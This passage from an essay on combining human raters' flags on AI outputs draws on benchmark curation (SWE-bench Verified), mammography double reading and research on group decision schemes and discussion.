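| 5 | 2 | 47.2% | 2.3% | 87.6% | 83.2% |
| 11 | 3 | 68.7% | 1.5% | 92.5% | 81.6% |
| 21 | 4 | 91.4% | 1.9% | 96.8% | 80.5% |

Adding raters eventually made these panels worse under majority rule, but with a suitable threshold it steadily improves them. The figures assume that all errors are equally noticeable, so the gains would be smaller if raters shared blind spots. If each rater flags a well-hidden error only 5% of the time, no more often than they flag a sound output, no threshold can separate the two.

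Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, give the general condition for large groups. The share of members who must raise a flag before the group does must lie between the false-flag rate *f* and the detection rate *s*. This works because, as the group grows, the share of raters who flag an output settles near *f* if the output is sound and near *s* if it contains an error. In the example, the threshold must lie between 5% and 30%, so majority rule, at 50%, is too high. Requiring only one flag becomes too low a threshold as the group grows, and with 21 raters it rejects 66% of sound outputs.

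In one of Marshall and colleagues' simulations, the condition to detect was present 70% of the time, but a false alarm was penalised ten times as heavily as a miss, so individuals rarely raised the alarm. As groups grew, the accuracy of majority voting fell towards 30%, because large groups never raised the alarm. With a threshold of 3.5% instead of a majority, accuracy rose towards 100%.

#### How raters' caution changes the calculation

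Bayes' rule and Marshall and colleagues' analysis seem to conflict over rare errors. Under the formula above, rarer errors need more flags to reach the same level of confidence, because the prior odds of an error are lower. Marshall and colleagues conclude that when the target is rare, or false alarms are harmful, groups should typically act on alarms from fewer than half their members.

The difference is that the formula holds *s* and *f* fixed, as did an earlier solution by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan in 1997, while Marshall and colleagues let individuals adjust how much evidence they require. A person who expects few errors, or for whom a false alarm has serious consequences, requires stronger evidence before flagging one. That lowers the false-flag rate, but it also lowers the detection rate, often to below one half. Each remaining alarm is then stronger evidence of an error, and a group that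 also required a majority would be applying the same caution twice.

Raters of AI outputs may well behave the same way. If a developer announces that one flag will discard an output, raters may become warier of flagging, and rates measured under the old rule would then no longer apply. It is safer to measure *s* and *f* under the instructions and aggregation rule that the project will use.

### SWE-bench Verified

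OpenAI used a one-flag rule to build SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether AI models can repair faults in real software. The raters judged test problems rather than AI outputs, but OpenAI faced the same question of how to combine their judgements. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and writes a repair, which the model's developers check by running hidden tests. A bad problem, such as one whose tests reject correct repairs, makes a capable model look weak.

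OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. Three developers separately rated each problem on the clarity of its description and the fairness of its tests, using a scale from 0 to 3 where 2 or more meant a serious fault. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three scores and discarded every problem that scored 2 or more on either measure, along with problems that had other major faults. As the company pointed out, this means one rater's flag was enough to discard a problem.

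OpenAI said it chose this rule because annotators easily miss faults and because the faults can be ambiguous. The rule removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI accepted that this was probably overzealous but wanted high confidence in the problems that remained.

The choice made sense because OpenAI needed only 500 problems and had 1,699 to pick from, so losing a good one did little harm, while a bad one would distort every later score. But the filtering may have removed more of the time-consuming problems. About 22% of the original problems would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% in the final set, even though OpenAI kept as many as it could of those rated at an hour or more. Reviewers may have found more to object to in long, complicated problems.

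#### The 2026 audit

Even this strict rule let many faults through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138.

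In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests, for instance, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1% had other faults. The original reviewers had instructions to look for unfair tests, yet all three had accepted the tests in each of these problems.

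The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. Models keep failing problems with unfair tests, so the audited group was bound to contain a higher share of them than the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one.

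The audit does not support majority rule. Any problem with no flags would also pass a majority vote, so majority rule would have let through all 82 of these problems and others. The one-flag rule probably removed most of the bad problems. If even half of the roughly 1,160 that OpenAI discarded were flawed, the reviewers caught about seven times as many flawed problems as the audit found among those that passed. But the audit does show that the absence of flags from three reviewers can be weak evidence that a problem is sound, and that six reviewers working with a record of failed attempts can find faults that three reviewers missed.

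OpenAI also found that models had seen some of SWE-bench Verified's problems in training, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation too. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, escalated disagreements, and classed 34.1% of the benchmark as broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, arrived at 27.4%. Neither figure can be taken as the true error rate, because the two reviews used different thresholds for calling a task broken and neither looked closely at tasks the filter had passed.

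### Medical images

Breast screening offers better evidence about thresholds, because doctors eventually learn which patients had cancer. A radiologist examines a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A recall corresponds to a flag, and early cancers, like subtle errors, can be hard to see.

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, compared rules for combining judgements, using 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists, chose the threshold on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half, and repeated this 2,500 times.

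On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. With a threshold tuned to find more cancers, groups of five detected 86.1% of them and recalled about as many healthy women as one radiologist did. With a threshold tuned to reduce false alarms, the groups recalled 22.6% of healthy women and found about as many cancers as one radiologist did. Majority rule also beat single radiologists, as theory predicts when the detection rate is above one half and the false-flag rate is below it.

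The groups improved less than they would have if the readers' errors had been independent. In that case, a majority of five readers with these average rates would detect 91% of cancers and recall 21% of healthy women, improving both rates at once. The radiologists evidently tended to misread the same images. Even so, Wolf and colleagues found that the groups outperformed their best member, and that the benefit of adding readers levelled off at about nine.

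#### Results from routine screening

The radiologists in that study were reading a test set. By contrast, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covered 106,093 mammograms from routine screening in the Netherlands. Two of eight radiologists read each mammogram, and two of 21 radiographers, the staff who take the images, gave a separate joint verdict. By following the women for two years, the researchers could estimate what different referral rules would have achieved.

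| Who reads, and when they refer | Cancers detected | Women referred | Referred women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 63.9% | 1.24% | 37.4% |
| Two radiologists, after discussing disagreements | 68.6% | 1.36% | 36.5% |
| Two radiologists, on any flag | 68.8% | 1.39% | 36.0% |
| One radiologist and two radiographers, on any flag | 75.2% | 1.96% | 27.9% |
| Two radiologists and two radiographers, on any flag | 76.9% | 2.04% | 27.4% |

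Compared with one radiologist, the four readers would have found 100 more cancers and referred about 750 more women who did not have cancer. That is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than seven or eight times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Duijm and colleagues judged that the referral rate would still be cost-effective in the Dutch programme.

Having two radiologists discuss their disagreements made almost no difference compared with referring every patient whom either one flagged. One likely reason is that the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, which probably left fewer open disagreements. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* provides a cleaner comparison, because its second readers did not know the first reader's verdict. Their recalls added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first readers had found among 99,013 screens, but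 also added 530 false alarms, or about 6.5 for each extra cancer.

These studies also show how often a minority flag is right. In the Dutch data, the radiographers alone flagged 713 mammograms, and about 9% of those women had cancer, compared with 0.7% of all women screened. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed 815 cases on which two readers had disagreed. After discussion, staff recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers, about 5% of the disputed cases. Most of the contested flags were false, but the women flagged were much more likely than average to have cancer. A one-flag rule makes sense for such cases if a miss would do enough harm, or if a second check can filter out false flags with little effort.

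### A single careless or hostile rater

One objection to requiring unanimous approval is that it gives every rater a veto. In the worked example, if one of the three raters flags everything, the panel rejects every output. If that rater instead flags half of all outputs at random, the panel rejects 55% of the sound ones.

Smaller differences between raters matter too. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, and their false-flag rates ranged from 15% to 66%. Under a one-flag rule, a panel that included the radiologist at the top of that range would recall at least 66% of healthy women, even if none of its members were careless or hostile.

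Unanimous rejection has the reverse weakness, since one rater who approves everything can block every rejection. Under unanimous approval, the other two raters in the example would still catch 51% of errors. A majority vote would catch only 9%, because both of them would have to flag the same output. This is a reason to prefer the one-flag rule if careless raters are most likely to click "approve" to finish quickly.

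Requiring two flags from a larger panel removes the single-rater veto without lowering the detection rate. With seven raters like those in the example, a two-flag rule catches 67.1% of errors and rejects 4.4% of sound outputs. Three raters with a one-flag rule catch about as many errors but reject 14.3% of sound outputs. The larger panel requires four more ratings per output.

A developer can reduce that problem by asking for more ratings only where the panel disagrees. In the example, about 196 of every 1,000 outputs draw exactly one flag from three raters, and each of these has a 45% chance of containing an error. If two more raters both approve the output, the chance falls to 31%. If one of them flags it, the chance rises to 78%. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test uses the same principle, which is to collect evidence until the odds pass an upper or lower limit.

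Raters who flag far too much are also fairly easy to find. An ordinary rater in the example flags 10% of outputs, so one who flags half of them stands out within a few dozen items. Developers can then use gold items to check whether the extra flags are correct. They can also screen raters beforehand. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's engineers carefully labelled 50 problems, and applicants had to pass a test based on them. If a rater flags at random, *s* equals *f*, so each of their verdicts multiplies the odds by 1 and has no effect.

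A hostile rater who wants to block only a few specific outputs is much harder to catch. Someone who otherwise judges honestly but adds false flags to 1% of outputs will flag about 11% instead of 10%, a difference that could easily be chance, and will probably pass every gold item. A two-flag rule limits the damage because the rater needs an accomplice or an honest colleague's mistaken flag on the same output. With a one-flag rule, the main protection is requiring raters to give a reason that someone else can check.

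## Social decision schemes and the truth-wins rule

Rules that count flags treat a correct flag and a mistaken one alike. People who can talk may do better, because a member who has found the right answer can show the others why it is right. The group may then adopt that answer even though most members began with another. Psychologists have studied how often this happens since the 1930s, mostly using puzzles and test questions with known answers. Much of this work relies on the *social decision scheme*, a table that gives the probability of each group decision for each split of opinion among the members.

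### Davis's theory

The psychologist James Davis set out the theory of social decision schemes in 1973, in *Group decision and social interaction*. The theory tries to explain a group's decision from the preferences its members held before discussion. It treats the discussion only as a hypothesis about how those preferences combine, so a researcher needs to record the initial preferences and the final decision, but not who spoke or who gave way.

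The method has five steps:

1. List every way in which the group's members can split. Five members choosing between a right and a wrong answer can split in six ways, from all five right to none. With *r* members and *m* possible answers there are C(*r* + *m* − 1, *r*) splits, so four members and three answers already give 15.
2. Find out how often each split occurs. Researchers usually have the members answer alone first. They can also calculate the frequencies from the rate at which individuals succeed.
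3. Choose a scheme, which assigns to each split a probability of each group decision.
4. Multiply the frequency of each split by the probability of a right decision after that split, and add up the results.
5. Compare this prediction with what real groups decided, and repeat the comparison for other schemes.

If *q*ₖ is the probability that exactly *k* of *n* members are right, and *d*ₖ is the probability that a group with *k* right members decides correctly, then

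P(group right) = Σ *q*ₖ × *d*ₖ,

where the sum runs over every *k* from 0 to *n*. The values of *q*ₖ describe the members, while the values of *d*ₖ describe what the discussion does with their opinions.

Researchers have tested many schemes, including these four:

- **Truth-wins:** the group is right whenever at least one member is right.
- **Truth-supported wins:** the group is right whenever at least two members are right.
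- **Majority:** the group adopts the answer that more than half of its members hold.
- **Proportionality:** the probability that the group adopts an answer equals the share of members who hold it, as if the group picked one member at random and went along with that person.

Only truth-wins and truth-supported wins depend on which answer is correct, so a researcher can apply the majority and proportionality schemes without knowing the right answer.

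### Five members who are each right 30% of the time

Suppose a group has five members, each right with probability 0.3 independently of the others. The table gives the frequency of each split and the probability that the group decides correctly under each scheme.

| Members who are right | How often | Truth-wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
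| 1 | 36.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 13.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Group is right** | | **83%** | **47%** | **16%** | **30%** |

The same five people are right 83% of the time under truth-wins and 16% of the time under majority. Truth-wins and truth-supported wins give different results only in the 36% of groups where one member is right and four are wrong. Proportionality leaves the group exactly as accurate as a single member, and majority makes it less accurate, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts when members are usually wrong.

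The schemes are much harder to tell apart on easy questions. If each member is right 80% of the time, a group of five is right 99.97% of the time under truth-wins, 99.3% under truth-supported wins and 94.2% under majority. An experiment to distinguish them therefore needs questions that most people get wrong, or at least a separate analysis of the groups in which most members were wrong.

A group's overall success rate doesn't identify its scheme either. Suppose that groups of five adopted the right answer 57% of the time whenever at least one member held it, no matter how many others did. They would be right 47% of the time overall, the same as groups that follow truth-supported wins, but they would adopt a lone correct member's answer far more often. To distinguish the two schemes, a researcher has to compare predictions with decisions separately for each split between correct and incorrect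 members.

Group size matters for a similar reason. In a group of three, two correct members are already a majority, so truth-supported wins and majority always give the same result. The classic experiments mostly used groups of four or more, where the schemes differ. If a correct rater needs one ally to prevail, three raters who discuss an output will catch no more errors than three who vote.

### The Lorge–Solomon formula

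Truth-wins has a simple formula, which predates Davis's theory by 18 years. A member who is right with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* members succeed or fail independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(group right) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, this gives 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, the truth-wins figure in the table.

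Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, introduced the formula to cast doubt on the popular claim that exchange between members helps groups solve puzzles. Shaw had drawn that conclusion about twenty years earlier, after finding that groups solved puzzles more often than individuals did. Lorge and Solomon pointed out that a group of four has four chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle, so it will beat the average individual even if its members only accept the solution once one of them finds it.

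They tested the formula on Shaw's data. She had given three puzzles to 21 students who worked alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three. In another, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross in a boat that holds two, and the missionaries must never be outnumbered. The third is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

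| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Formula's prediction for groups of four | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 46% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 33% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Chance could easily explain the difference between prediction and result for the husbands and the discs, but not for the missionaries, where a gap that large would arise only about 3% of the time if the formula held. With only five groups, the test would have missed all but large departures from the formula.

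#### Puzzles with more than one stage

The groups did better than predicted on every puzzle, so Lorge and Solomon proposed a second model. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and some people can solve only the first while others can solve only the second. A group with one of each can solve a puzzle that none of its members could solve alone. For the husbands-and-wives puzzle, Lorge and Solomon assumed that 15% of people could solve both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. Groups of four should then succeed 61% of the time, close to the 60% that Shaw observed.

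Lorge and Solomon chose those percentages partly because they matched the result, so the agreement shows only that the explanation is possible. Shaw's notes give the explanation some independent support, since 13 of the 21 individuals went wrong on the first move but none of the five groups did.

Raters could pool partial knowledge in the same way. Suppose an AI system's answer recommends an adult dose for a child. One rater notices the patient's age but doesn't know that the dose depends on it. Another knows that it does but overlooks the age. Working alone, neither rater flags the answer, so any rule that counts separate flags will accept it. If the two talked, they might quickly find the error.

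#### A baseline that ignores bad discussions

Later researchers used the formula as a baseline. In *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, Hoppe described it as a prediction of how groups would perform if interaction did not help them. A group that exceeds the baseline has gained something from working together, while a group that falls short had a member who could solve the problem but failed to make use of that person.

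Lorge and Solomon used a statistical test that could detect only groups doing better than the formula, because they did not expect "an unable majority preventing an able minority from solving the problem". That was a reasonable assumption for river-crossing puzzles, where anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the moves. But a developer most needs to know whether two raters who have missed an error will accept the word of a third who has found it, and the assumption takes for granted that they will.

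### Tasks on which a member can show the answer

Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who studied group problem solving, explained the differences between tasks by how far an answer can be shown to be correct. *Intellective* tasks, such as solving a simple equation, are at one end of his scale and have a demonstrably correct answer. *Judgemental* tasks, such as choosing the best painting in a show, are at the other end and call for an evaluation that no demonstration can settle. Many tasks lie somewhere between. Laughlin's *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (2011) concentrated on the intellective end, in which he included algebra, analogies, vocabulary and logical reasoning.

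*Demonstrability* is the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis named four conditions for it:

1. The group's members agree on a system of ideas within which the problem has an answer, such as arithmetic or the rules of a language.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when somebody proposes one.
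4. The member who can solve it has enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

The tenfold overdose can meet all four conditions. The raters agree that published dosing guidance settles the question, and the guidance gives a figure. The two who found the dose plausible can compare that figure with the answer, and the third needs only a moment to point it out. The fourth condition fails if the raters work separately and cannot exchange messages. It may also fail if the developer pays by the item, because a rater who stops to argue earns less.

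The third condition is the most troubling for AI developers. One rater may notice a wrong step in a long proof that the other two cannot follow. To them, a correct objection sounds much like a confused one, and they have no good reason to prefer either to the model's fluent text. In stating the problem, the UK AI Security Institute assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters. The third condition will hold less often as this gap in knowledge grows. On research tasks without clear evaluation criteria, the raters may not even share a system of ideas, in which case the first condition fails too.

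An error can therefore be subtle because it is hard to notice or because it is hard to prove. A misplaced decimal point in a table of sixty numbers is hard to notice, but whoever finds it can prove it to anyone. A mistaken assumption about cause and effect in a research plan may be as hard to notice and also hard to prove. The detection rate *s* measures only how often raters notice an error, so after discussion a group may be much more likely to recognize one kind of error than another with the same detection rate.

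According to Laughlin and Ellis, the more demonstrable the correct answer is, the fewer members have to favour it before the group adopts it. One member should be enough on a fully intellective task, two when the answer is harder to demonstrate, and a majority when no answer can be shown to be correct.

### Experiments on what groups do

#### The same groups on two tests

The cleanest test of the idea gives the same people two tasks that differ in demonstrability, so that a difference in the best scheme cannot be due to differences between people. Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues did this with 501 high school girls in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups on two different intellective tasks* (1976). The students took two tests alone, then took both again, some in cooperative groups of four and the rest alone as a comparison. The researchers compared ten schemes at each of three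 levels of ability.

One of the tests was the Remote Associates Test, which gives three words and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". Few people find such answers quickly, but hardly anyone doubts a correct one after hearing it. Truth-wins fitted the groups' results best, as the researchers had predicted.

The other was the Otis test, a general test of mental ability with many kinds of question. No simple scheme predicted the results well. When three or four members knew the answer, groups behaved as truth-supported wins predicts. Groups also gained something by working together when two members knew the answer, and even when none did. But a member who alone knew the answer faced strong pressure to conform. Groups talked these students out of correct answers, though many of the students had presumably seen the same groups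 accept a word-puzzle answer that only they had found.

#### A vocabulary test on which a correct member needs support

The year before, *Group size, member ability, and social decision schemes on an intellective task* (Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues, 1975) had used the first part of the Terman Concept Mastery Test, a difficult vocabulary test that asks whether two words mean the same or the opposite. In the study, 510 college students took the test alone, then took it again either alone or in groups of two to five. Each group contained only high-ability or only low-ability students.

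Truth-supported wins fitted best of the nine schemes that Laughlin and colleagues had specified in advance. The pattern was clearer in larger groups and in groups of high ability. The researchers then derived a tenth scheme from the decisions of 240 four-person groups in an earlier study and tested it on the new groups. This scheme combined truth-supported wins with strong pressure against a single correct member and some improvement when no member had been right. It fitted better than any of the nine.

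A vocabulary question has a correct answer, like a word puzzle, but a student who knows a rare word can't prove it without a dictionary. A second student who knows the word provides some evidence, since two people who reached the same answer separately are less likely to have imagined it. That would explain why one supporter makes such a difference. It also suggests that giving the groups a dictionary would have moved them towards truth-wins, although the researchers did not test this.

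#### Finding a rule and rejecting a wrong one

Showing that something is wrong may be easier than showing that it is right. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991) reports two experiments in which groups of four and people working alone tried to infer a general rule from evidence. In such a task, a hypothesis that contradicts the evidence is demonstrably wrong, but one that fits the evidence may still be false because other hypotheses may fit just as well.

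In the first experiment, groups proposed the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four individuals did. The second-best of four succeeds only if at least two of them do, so this is roughly the level expected under truth-supported wins. But groups matched the best of the four at avoiding hypotheses that contradicted the evidence. In the second experiment, they matched the best individual on both measures. They had more time, which is part of the fourth condition of demonstrability, but the researchers had also changed the amount of material, so the extra time may not fully explain the improvement.

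These results are mildly encouraging for raters, because a rater who flags an output is claiming that something in it is wrong, and a single contradiction can prove that. They are less encouraging about pooled knowledge, because as evidence accumulated, groups proposed more hypotheses that no member had brought to the group, and very few of those were correct.

#### Groups that exceed the truth-wins level

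Groups can do better than truth-wins predicts. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants worked out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers by proposing equations and learning the results. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups, but adding a fourth or fifth member brought no further gain. Each trial calls for an idea, a calculation and a check, so members can contribute at several points, much as in Lorge and Solomon's model with stages.

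Results on the Wason selection task are similar. Participants see four cards and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, cite earlier work in which about 9% of individuals and 75% of groups solved it. With *p* = 0.09, the Lorge–Solomon formula predicts 38% for a group of five, and a group would need 15 members to reach 75%. The two percentages come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Some of these groups probably reached an answer through discussion that no member had at the start.

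#### Syllogisms and the trouble with overall fit

Massolo and Traversi ran a new test of the schemes in 2025 with psychology students in Argentina. The students judged whether the conclusions of eight syllogisms followed logically, first alone and then in groups of four or five. The 24 groups gave 192 answers in total. Individuals were right 71% of the time and groups 78%. Massolo and Traversi then counted how many of the group answers matched each scheme's predictions. Truth-wins matched 78.6%, truth-supported wins 77.1% and majority (which they defined as two-thirds of the members) 69.3%. They concluded that truth-wins described the groups best.

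The details suggest a less hopeful reading. Truth-wins leads truth-supported wins by only three answers out of 192. Most of the agreement comes from groups in which several members were right from the start, where the schemes make the same prediction. When only one member was right beforehand, the group answered correctly in 27% of cases. Proportionality would predict 20% for a group of five and 25% for a group of four, so a lone correct member did hardly better than if the group had picked a member's answer at random.

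The percentages also imply that at least one member had been right beforehand in 41 of the 42 cases where the group was wrong. In groups with only one correct member, three-quarters of the wrong answers involved invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The low success rate may therefore reflect this type of argument more than any general weakness of minorities. Still, subtle errors in AI outputs often pose the same problem, because they sound true.

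In a second study with 111 students, Massolo and Traversi kept the logical forms of the arguments but changed their subject to abortion. Groups again outperformed individuals, but a majority rule now described their decisions better than the truth-wins rule. An argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject, so the correct answers were in principle as demonstrable as before. Whether a member can convince the group of a correct answer evidently depends on the other members as well as on the problem.

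### Why truth-wins cannot be a rule for counting votes

Truth-wins describes what some groups do on some tasks. A developer cannot adopt it as an aggregation rule, as they could majority rule, because the person tallying the votes doesn't know which are correct. Psychologists can calculate what truth-wins predicts because they have an answer key, but a developer who had a key for the outputs under review would not need raters.

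The worked example shows how much depends on the missing information. The table groups 1,000 outputs by how many of three raters flagged them, and lists how each rule treats each group.

| Flags | Outputs with an error | Sound outputs | One flag rejects | Majority rule | Truth-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 686 | Accept all | Accept all | Accept all |
| 1 | 88 | 108 | Reject all | Accept all | Reject the 88, accept the 108 |
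| 2 | 38 | 6 | Reject all | Reject all | Reject the 38, accept the 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.1 | Reject all | Reject all | Reject all |
| **Correctly labelled** | | | **817** | **837** | **931** |

A panel that followed truth-wins would judge 93% of outputs correctly. With these raters, no rule that only counts flags can exceed 84%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the row with one flag, where truth-wins separates 88 correct flags from 108 mistaken ones that look the same in the tally.

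The unanimous-approval rule, which rejects an output if any rater flags it, is easy to mistake for truth-wins because both catch 65.7% of errors. The Lorge–Solomon formula gives this figure for both rules, with the detection rate *s* in place of *p*. The rules treat sound outputs in nearly opposite ways. Under truth-wins, a sound output can be accepted on one rater's correct approval despite two mistaken flags. The unanimous-approval rule rejects 108 of the 800 sound outputs because of a single mistaken flag, even though the other two raters correctly approved them.

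#### Members who know what they don't know

*Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011) includes a mathematical model of truth-wins for questions with two possible answers, such as which of two images has the higher contrast. This version of truth-wins has a further assumption, that no member is ever confidently wrong. Each member either knows the right answer or is aware of not knowing it and guesses.

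Someone who knows the answer with probability *R* and otherwise guesses is right with probability *P* = *R* + (1 − *R*)/2, so *R* = 2*P* − 1. A person who is right 65% of the time therefore knows the answer only 30% of the time. In a group of three such people, at least one knows the answer with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. If none does, the group guesses and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 0.657 + 0.343/2 ≈ 83%. A majority vote among the same three people would be right about 72% of the time, because the guessers can outvote the one who knows.

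The advantage of truth-wins over majority voting grows with the size of the group. Migdał and colleagues measure performance by how steeply accuracy rises as the task gets easier. For a group of nine equally able members, that slope is about 2.5 times as steep as one member's under majority voting and nine times as steep under truth-wins. The researchers caution that "the absence of false observations is a strong requirement", which their other models don't have. They don't expect truth-wins to describe judgements of contrast, because people can sincerely misperceive it.

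Raters who miss a subtle error seldom meet the requirement. The two who found the overdose plausible didn't think they were guessing, and in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who found nothing against a model's answer took that as a reason to believe it. A rating form with only two buttons makes this worse because it records "I checked this and it is right" and "I noticed nothing wrong" as the same approval. Adding an "I can't tell" button would let some raters report that they don't know, but it wouldn't help with those who don't realise it.

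Counting votes reproduces truth-wins in one special case, when raters never flag a sound output (*f* = 0). Every flag is then correct, and an approval may mean only that the rater found nothing. In the example, rejecting any output with at least one flag catches 65.7% of errors and rejects no sound outputs, so it judges about 93% of outputs correctly, the same as truth-wins. Real raters do flag sound outputs by mistake, but a developer can have someone check the reasons for each flag and discard the flags that fail. Adjudication of this kind is meant to imitate truth-wins, and it depends on the same four conditions because the checker must be able to recognise a correct objection.

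## Discussion among raters and the fate of a correct minority

If raters talk before they label an output, the one who noticed an error can explain it to the others, or the others can talk that rater out of it. Experiments on group discussion show both outcomes. In some, a single correct member persuaded the group nearly every time, while in others most lone correct members convinced nobody.

### The Wason card-selection task

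Discussion has worked best on puzzles with a short proof. One example is the Wason card-selection task, which Massolo and Traversi mention. Its four cards might show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Many people choose E and 4, the cards that match the rule's wording. The right choice is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Few people work this out on their own, but most can follow the explanation.

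In 1998 Moshman and Geil found that 70% to 80% of participants solved the task when they discussed it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of the same or similar people working alone. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports these figures in its review of earlier work and examines why groups do so well. A correct member might persuade the others with a good argument, or might just sound surer than they do. If confidence decides the outcome when raters discuss an AI output, a confident rater who has missed an error will prevail as easily as one who has found it.

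### Arguments and confidence

To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues first tested arguments without a speaker. They gave 42 students three short problems, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, not 10.) Each student then read a printed justification from an earlier participant, with no tone of voice and no claim to be certain. Students changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

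The next experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading one argument. Those who had been most confident were no less likely to change than the rest.

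Trouche and colleagues then gave the same puzzle to Swiss students, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share who solved it rose from 22% alone to 63% after discussion. Eleven groups included at least one member who had solved it alone, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five of them, only one member had been right and the others had all given the same wrong answer. The researchers excluded another group, which had a correct member but argued that some people, such as widowers, might count as neither married nor unmarried.

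#### When a correct answer is hard to defend

An experiment with 10-year-olds showed a limit to this success. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups that included a correct child adopted the right answer, but on a third, only 8 of 13 did. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children say €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price seems to cancel the first gain.

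Children who worked out the right total could show their sums. But Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children found it harder to explain why the wrong answer was wrong, and that confident children with the wrong answer often persuaded the group. A rater who flags an AI system's answer may face the same difficulty, because the system has usually given a plausible argument that the rater has to refute.

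Adults also sometimes follow the more confident person. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek of pairs who solved easy mathematics problems together. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. Good arguments can outweigh confidence, but in a 2013 study, Aramovich and Larson found that people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

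### Many small discussions within a crowd

Discussion can also improve answers that nobody in the group can prove. AISI cites *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) for its remark that discussion has outsize effects on accuracy. In the study, 5,180 people at a public event estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Everyone then answered all eight questions again alone.

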